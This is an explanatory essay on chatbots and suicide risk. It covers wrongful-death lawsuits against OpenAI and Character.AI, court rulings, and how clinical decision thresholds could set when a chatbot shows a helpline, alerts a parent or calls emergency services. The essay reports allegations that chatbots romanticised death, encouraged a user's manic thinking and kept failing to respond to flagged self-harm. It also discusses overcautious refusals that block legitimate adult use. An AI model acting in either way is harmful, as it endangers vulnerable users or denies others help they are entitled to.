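The parents' complaint mainly faults OpenAI for failing to act on signs of risk it had already detected. It alleges that the company's monitoring counted more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports the allegation that OpenAI used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If these numbers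 are right, even a threshold of 90% confidence would have flagged 23 of his messages, so a better classifier would have added little.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the lawsuit, calls the death a tragedy but denies that ChatGPT caused it. The company says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. It also accuses the family of quoting selectively from the chats, and has given the court the full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder. Outsiders therefore can't check either side's account against them.

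The 100 referrals support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT did not ignore the danger, but they also mean that it kept giving the same kind of response after that response had failed dozens of times. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death, but they are a poor reason to expect less care from a chatbot, because they are what made him vulnerable.

In a newer case, Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son, Mathias, into dark philosophical discussions and romanticised death. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

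Ending the conversation and calling the police are two of the responses that clinicians and people with experience of suicidal crises worry about most. A jury may still decide that either would have been better than what ChatGPT allegedly did. But if companies conclude from such cases that they should respond in these ways, they could reduce their legal risk while making things worse for many other users.

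### What the courts have decided

So far the main rulings have addressed whether and where the cases can proceed. The defendants in Garcia's case argued that Character.AI was a service, but the court treated it as a product because Garcia alleged harms caused by defects in its design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). That ruling let her use product liability law, but it did not establish that the design was defective or that it caused her son's death.

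The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. A settlement isn't an admission or a finding of fault, so her case didn't resolve whether there was causation.

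In February 2026 a California court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought the Raine suit and several others before one San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman. He approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 suits, and the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service that product liability law does not cover.

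In another procedural ruling, Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over two deaths, because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

The eight attorneys general, by contrast, mainly charge in their suits that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful, and they emphasize what it told parents. Florida made similar claims in June, so nine state courts will consider them in parallel. The cases may depend on what OpenAI said and knew, and a state could conceivably win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

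### Would better detection have prevented these deaths?

A death after chatbot use doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed to it. If ChatGPT's billion weekly users die by suicide at a rate of one per 10,000 a year, that is about 100,000 deaths a year, or roughly 1,900 a week. Many of these people will have used ChatGPT in their last days, and many will have used a search engine too. To show that the chatbot contributed, a family needs evidence from the conversations, such as the chatbot encouraging suicide or the person changing their plans after a particular reply.

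The lawsuits also claim both that the chatbot made a suicidal person worse and that it failed to rescue someone who was already in danger. These claims need different evidence. Better detection is directly relevant only to the second, and it is only one of the steps a rescue requires. The system has to notice the danger in time, the company has to act on the warning, and the response has to reach the person and change what they do.

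Suppose the chances of success at these four steps are 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%. The chance that all four succeed is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.072$$

or about 7%. Perfect detection would raise this only to 8%, while doubling the effectiveness of the response would raise it to 14%. The percentages are invented, but the weak point in both the Rottenberg and Raine cases seems to have come after detection. ChatGPT gave Rottenberg a helpline number, and Raine's parents say that OpenAI's system flagged their son's messages hundreds of times.

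Detection can still be useful, because a 7% chance of preventing a death would be valuable across thousands of people in danger. Whiteside describes to Frances a coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience, which stresses that most suicidal crises are brief, so even a delay might save someone.

Lawsuits also cover only cases where someone alleges harm. People who survived a suicidal crisis because a chatbot helped them have no reason to sue, and may never mention the help. Researchers therefore can't tell from a count of deaths whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to. They would need to compare similar groups of users who received different responses and find out what happened to them.

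### Who bears each error?

Adults who belong to no protected category are probably the most likely to be missed. Age rules, linked parents and several proposed federal laws may help protect a 15-year-old in crisis. But if the 26-year-old woman's remark about wishing she were dead, made while working on her cover letter, falls below the classifier's threshold, nothing else is likely to identify her.

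The lawsuits include many adults, though plaintiffs are not a representative sample of users because lawyers choose their cases. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents several plaintiffs, blames ChatGPT's humanlike design for the death of one of these adults, Joshua Enneking. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another suit, filed by a mother whose daughter confided in the chatbot on the night she died. Stricter age rules would not have helped these users.

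Users wrongly flagged as vulnerable include crime writers, bereaved people who want to talk about how someone died, helpline volunteers and students of suicide prevention. An average error rate can hide how often the same people are wrongly flagged. Suppose a million users are not at risk, and 1% of them regularly write about dark subjects. If a classifier wrongly flags 20% of this group and 0.8% of everyone else each week, its average weekly error rate for these million users is about 1%.

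| | Users | Wrongly flagged each week | Wrong flags per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write about dark subjects | 10,000 | 2,000 | About 10 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 7,920 | About 0.4 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,920 | About 0.5 |

The classifier's specificity is 99%, but 1% of users receive a fifth of the wrong flags. Each of them receives about ten a year, while a typical user goes more than two years between flags. This is a nuisance if a flag only displays a banner, but if someone reads the flagged user's messages, the company is in effect monitoring people because of their profession or grief.

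The same flag can do more harm to one person than to another. A welfare check is more dangerous for people in groups at higher risk of police violence, and a parental alert is more dangerous for a child with a hostile parent. A classifier could therefore harm some groups more than others even if its error rates were the same for all of them.

People with a stable diagnosis can suffer both errors. If the novelist tells the chatbot that she has bipolar disorder, a crude system may treat every gloomy paragraph as a symptom. After repeated interruptions, she may stop mentioning the diagnosis. If she later becomes manic, she may sound cheerful and full of plans, and a classifier built to detect despair could miss the episode. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a related allegation against OpenAI by a man with bipolar disorder, who survived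 the attempt and says that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour beforehand.

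## Which threshold should trigger which response?

How sure a company should be that a user is in danger before it acts depends on what it plans to do. A needless banner wastes a few seconds of the novelist's time, but a needless police visit could frighten her badly, so the company should be much surer before it sends anyone to her door. Medicine has a simple rule for working out how much surer.

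### Deriving the rule

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out the rule in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient before they know if the patient is ill. Applying it to a chatbot requires one probability and the harm from each of the two possible errors.

- $p$ is the probability that the user is really at risk.
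- $C_1$ is the net cost of acting on someone who is not at risk, compared with leaving that person alone. It includes wasted time, embarrassment and lost privacy.
- $C_2$ is the net cost of not acting on someone who is at risk, compared with acting. It counts only the harm that the response would have prevented, minus any harm that the response itself would have done to that person.

If the company acts, the chance that it does so needlessly is $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)C_1$. If it does nothing, the expected cost is $pC_2$. The company should act when doing nothing costs more:

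$$pC_2 > (1-p)C_1$$

Solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) work through a case of suspected ovarian cancer. They assume that 95% of patients with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those treated, so $C_2$ is 95 − 15 = 80. Needless surgery severely harms 5% of patients, so $C_1$ is 5. Doctors should therefore operate when the probability of cancer exceeds 5 ÷ 85, or about 6%.

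A developer who minimised the number of mistakes in the same data would have chosen a threshold of 31%. That would have reduced needless operations but lowered sensitivity from 98% to 88%. Minimising mistakes treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, which few patients would accept.

### Three responses, three thresholds

Nobody has measured these costs for chatbots, so the ratios below are only illustrations.

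| Response | How much worse a miss is than a needless response | Calculation | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 200 times | 1 ÷ 201 | 0.5% |
| Alert to a parent | 20 times | 1 ÷ 21 | About 5% |
| Call to emergency services | 2 times | 1 ÷ 3 | 33% |

On these figures, a teenager with a 10% chance of being at risk should see a banner, and the company should alert a parent, but it should not call the emergency services. No single threshold would suit all three responses. If the company used 5% for everything, it would send police or an ambulance to some users with only a 5% chance of being in danger. It would also withhold the banner from users whose chance is between 0.5% and 5%, who should see it.

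The meaning of "at risk" has to match the response too. When the woman with the cover letter says she wishes she were dead, she is very likely having at least passive suicidal thoughts, which is enough reason to give her a helpline number. An emergency call should depend on the chance that she is about to attempt suicide, which may be only 1% or 2%.

A classifier's positive predictive value can't replace this probability, because it is an average over everyone flagged. In the example of a billion users, about 12% of flagged people were at risk. Suppose half of them had a 22% chance of being at risk and the other half had a 2% chance. The average would justify alerting the parents of every flagged teenager, but the rule supports an alert only for those with a 22% chance.

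### Graded responses

A system needs more than a yes-or-no flag to apply different thresholds. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a paper on measuring suicide risk, argues that a system without levels of risk must either treat every disclosure as an emergency, which exhausts crisis services and burdens people at low risk, or give everyone the same mild response, which may be inadequate for someone in imminent danger. According to the paper, a proportionate response requires at least an ordered scale, though a person's risk can still change quickly.

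A company can also find out more before it chooses a response. Pauker and Kassirer's full method has two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests first between them. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a test is asking the user a direct question or having a person review the conversation.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of being in imminent danger, and the chatbot asks whether they intend to act on their thoughts soon. Suppose also that 60% of people in imminent danger would say yes, as would 2% of others. A yes raises the probability to 77%, well above the threshold for an emergency call. A no lowers it to about 4%, which still justifies offering a helpline number. The question therefore lets the chatbot respond differently to users who started with the same score. If no answer could change the response, asking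 would intrude on the user without any benefit.

In OpenAI's Trusted Contact scheme, human review serves this purpose. Before the review begins, ChatGPT encourages the user to reach out to their contact themselves and suggests ways to start the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that even a reviewed notification may not reflect exactly what the user is going through.

Companies describe their thresholds for parental alerts in words instead of probabilities. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) gives the threshold for Instagram searches as "a few searches within a short period of time". According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a person reviews every flagged chat with Meta AI, and the company alerts the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* says it is better to risk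 a false alarm than to stay silent.

These statements show that both companies consider a missed case worse than a needless alert, but any threshold below 50% would fit that view. If the companies gave a numerical threshold, readers could calculate how much worse. For example, if Meta alerted parents whenever the probability reached 10%, it would be treating a missed case as nine times worse than a needless alert.

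Each false alarm can also do more harm as alarms become more common. The Record reports Meta's concern that too many notifications would make them "less useful overall". A parent who has received five needless alerts may ignore the sixth. A system that sends many alerts should therefore have a higher threshold than one that sends few.

### How reliable are these thresholds?

People disagree about how bad each error is. If one parent considers a missed crisis five times worse than a needless alert and another considers it 100 times worse, their alert thresholds are 17% and 1%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a patient's own values to the medical rule. There, a patient who gives the harms of treatment twice the weight needs to be twice as likely to have the disease before treatment makes sense.

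Disagreement leaves the company with a range of defensible thresholds. Wynants and colleagues recommend reporting a model's results at several of them. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that does this for hospital staff. Before choosing a threshold, they see the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value at each one. A chatbot company could show the same figures to a panel of users, including people who have been through a suicidal crisis.

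The right threshold also depends on whose interests it serves. A missed suicide may bring a lawsuit, while a needless police visit costs the company almost nothing. If the company considers a missed suicide 99 times worse than a needless visit, it will call the emergency services at a probability of 1%. A user who considers a missed suicide only twice as bad would want the company to wait until 33%. Near the company's threshold, police would visit about 99 people who were not in danger for each one who was. If a response might drive customers away, as frequent interruptions might, the company could instead set the threshold too high to protect its revenue.

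Poor calibration shifts the threshold without anyone noticing. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 33 of every 100 users with a score of 33% are at risk. If the scores are four times too high, users with a score of 33% have a true risk of about 8%. The company then makes 11 needless emergency calls for each justified one, when it had judged only two acceptable. Scores that are too low delay help.

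Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, write that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration. Developers can often correct poor calibration. In *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model*, a hospital system's predictions were miscalibrated at first and improved after adjustment. To do this, a chatbot company would need to know which users were really at risk, but it usually has only experts' opinions of their messages. A score that is right on average can also be wrong for a group such as crime writers, whose true risk may be far below what their words suggest.

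### What if the response doesn't work?

The value of $C_2$ depends on how much good the response does. Let $L$ be the harm that an at-risk user faces, $h$ the share of it that the response prevents, and $k$ the harm that the response does to that user. Then

$$C_2 = hL - k$$

Suppose $C_1$ is 1, $L$ is 10 and $k$ is 1. If an emergency call prevents 30% of the harm, $C_2$ is 2 and the threshold is 33%, as in the table. If it prevents only 20%, $C_2$ falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 50%. At 10%, $C_2$ is zero, and the company has no reason to call even if it is certain of the danger.

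Below that point, the response makes things worse for the people it was meant to help. An alert to Amara's father could be the wrong response at any probability. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of child safety experts, raises the same concern about guardians who monitor young users.

Suicide-prevention programmes also need different thresholds for different responses. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) ran the simulation of follow-up contact and cognitive behavioural therapy that Spittal and colleagues discuss. They calculated what share of flagged patients would have to attempt suicide within a year for each response to be worth its cost.

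| Response | Yearly health-care cost per patient | Reduction in suicide attempts | Share needed | Share needed if the response is half as effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up contact | $96 | 17% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

Therapy prevents more attempts but costs 11 times as much, so it needs a higher share. If either response were half as effective, the share needed would roughly double. Ross and colleagues point out that American guidelines also use a low threshold for blood thinners, which they recommend offering to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

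A chatbot company can't adopt these figures directly. The evidence for both treatments comes mostly from people who sought help at an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. They may respond differently from someone whom software flagged while they were writing a cover letter. A banner is also a much weaker response than a series of phone calls, and can be worth showing at a low probability only because it costs so little.

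### Four users, three definitions

The threshold rule says when to act on a probability, but a company still needs some way to estimate it. The clinical, age and behavioural definitions treat these four users very differently:

- An adult novelist with no mental illness is writing a suicide scene.
- A 17-year-old is doing homework.
- An adult with stable bipolar disorder wants recipes.
- A man with no diagnosis hints at suicide after losing his job.

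| User | Clinical definition | Age rule | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | Not covered | Not covered | May raise a false alarm |
| 17-year-old | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Adult with bipolar disorder | Covered if a diagnosis is enough, but not if the rule requires current impairment | Not covered | Not covered |
| Man who lost his job | Covered only if someone assesses him | Not covered | Covered if the threshold is low enough |

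The man is the only one of the four who may be in immediate danger. Rules based on age or existing diagnoses miss him. A behavioural score can find him, but only with a low threshold, because his hint is weaker evidence than an explicit statement. At that threshold, the score may also flag the novelist.

Combining the definitions helps only if the company does it the right way.

| Combination | Man who lost his job | The other three |
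|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis or an age under 18 | Missed | Covers the 17-year-old and the adult with bipolar disorder |
| At least two of the three definitions | Missed | Covers nobody |
| Any one of the three definitions | Found if the score is high enough | May cover all of them |
| A low behavioural threshold, followed by a clinical question | Found if he answers honestly | The novelist may have to answer one question |

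The last combination is the best of these. Suppose the man says he has become a burden to his family. In the earlier example, about 3% of people who wrote such a remark were suicidal, which is six times the illustrative threshold for a banner and easily enough to justify a gentle question. If he answers that he has been thinking of ending his life, the chatbot can respond to that. The novelist can explain that she is writing fiction and carry on with her scene, and the chatbot doesn't ask the other two.

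This combination also misses the man if he denies his thoughts or if his hint is too faint for any classifier to detect. He is more likely to answer honestly, though, if he doesn't expect the police.

Age and diagnosis are still useful as context. Once a score has raised concern, age helps determine whether a parent might be involved. If a user has volunteered that they have bipolar disorder, the chatbot has more reason to ask about sleep when they describe grand plans at 4 a.m. Social support can matter too. Seyedsalehi and Fazel suggest that a clinician might use a higher threshold for psychiatric admission if the patient has plenty of support.

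An age rule can also protect the 17-year-old from gradual harms such as emotional dependence, which this comparison leaves out. The burden on her is small if the teen version answers homework questions normally. It would be larger if she were studying *Romeo and Juliet*, because Altman's rule against discussing suicide with teenagers, "even in a creative writing setting", would, taken literally, make the play's ending hard to discuss.

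### Protecting everyone by default

A company could instead build more protection into the ordinary chatbot, so that less depends on identifying vulnerable users. OpenAI already does some of this. Under its rules for model behaviour, ChatGPT should respect every user's real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress.

Such defaults reach people who never reveal that they are in trouble, including many whom a classifier would miss. The defaults create no health record and require no face scan from adults. Clinicians who want aftercare for everyone treated for self-harm, whatever their risk score, take a similar approach with a much smaller group.

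The threshold rule can also be used to judge which defaults are worthwhile. A default applies to every user, so the relevant probability is the base rate. If 0.15% of users are at risk in a given week, a default is worth having only if leaving an at-risk user without it is at least 666 times worse than imposing it on someone else. At the illustrative ratio of 200, showing everyone a banner fails this test. Preventing a companion chatbot from pleading with users to stay passes easily, because hardly anyone is worse off as a result.

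The answer also depends on whom the default is meant to help. About 5.8% of users on the hypothetical billion-user service had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. A default that benefited all of them, such as more careful replies about death, would require a ratio of only 16. But each person would probably benefit less in an ordinary week, which makes that ratio harder to reach.

Stricter defaults make chatbots less useful to adults. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide with anyone would protect a few users from harmful replies, but it could not help a novelist, a nurse revising for an exam or a man trying to understand his brother's death with the subject. Altman describes OpenAI's policy as "Treat our adult users like adults". *GrandGuard* (2026), a paper on chatbot safety for older people, warns that safeguards can reduce older users' autonomy by refusing harmless requests.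 It focuses on specific risks, such as drug interactions and susceptibility to scams, instead of age alone.

Strict defaults can also lead companies back to classifying users. If a company treats everyone as a teenager until they prove otherwise, adults who want the full product have to submit an ID or a face scan. Altman concedes that ID checks compromise adults' privacy, but he considers the tradeoff worthwhile. A company can avoid this problem by choosing default protections that adults don't want to turn off.

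*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) raises a different objection, that one-size-fits-all safeguards are ineffective because psychological safety depends on the user. This is a good argument against relying on defaults alone, because a cheerful reply that suits most people could be dangerous for someone in a manic episode. But it doesn't show that a company should remove a default that helps some users and has no downside for the others.

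*Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, proposes a compromise. Users could say at sign-up why they want a companion, and the service could look for signs that someone is entering a risky kind of interaction. It would then recommend fewer high-risk characters and more mentors, without formally placing the user in a sensitive group. This avoids a lasting label, and a mistaken recommendation does little damage. The service would still be inferring vulnerability, so it would need to test those inferences and limit how long it kept them.

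Protecting every user the same way can't replace detection when the right response depends on what is happening to the user. Even in the Ash audit, the chatbot could make up for the classifier's misses only by recognising the danger itself. A company can put a helpline link in every menu, but several states require it to refer users who express suicidal thoughts, which it can't do without detecting those users. Sending alerts or making emergency calls requires even better evidence, because no company could reasonably do either by default.

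The child safety experts wanted chatbots to disclose their limitations throughout a conversation and to direct young people in trouble to trusted human support. A company can show the disclosures to every user, but the chatbot has to learn something about each teenager's situation to direct the right ones to help and to avoid sending them to someone who is hurting them.
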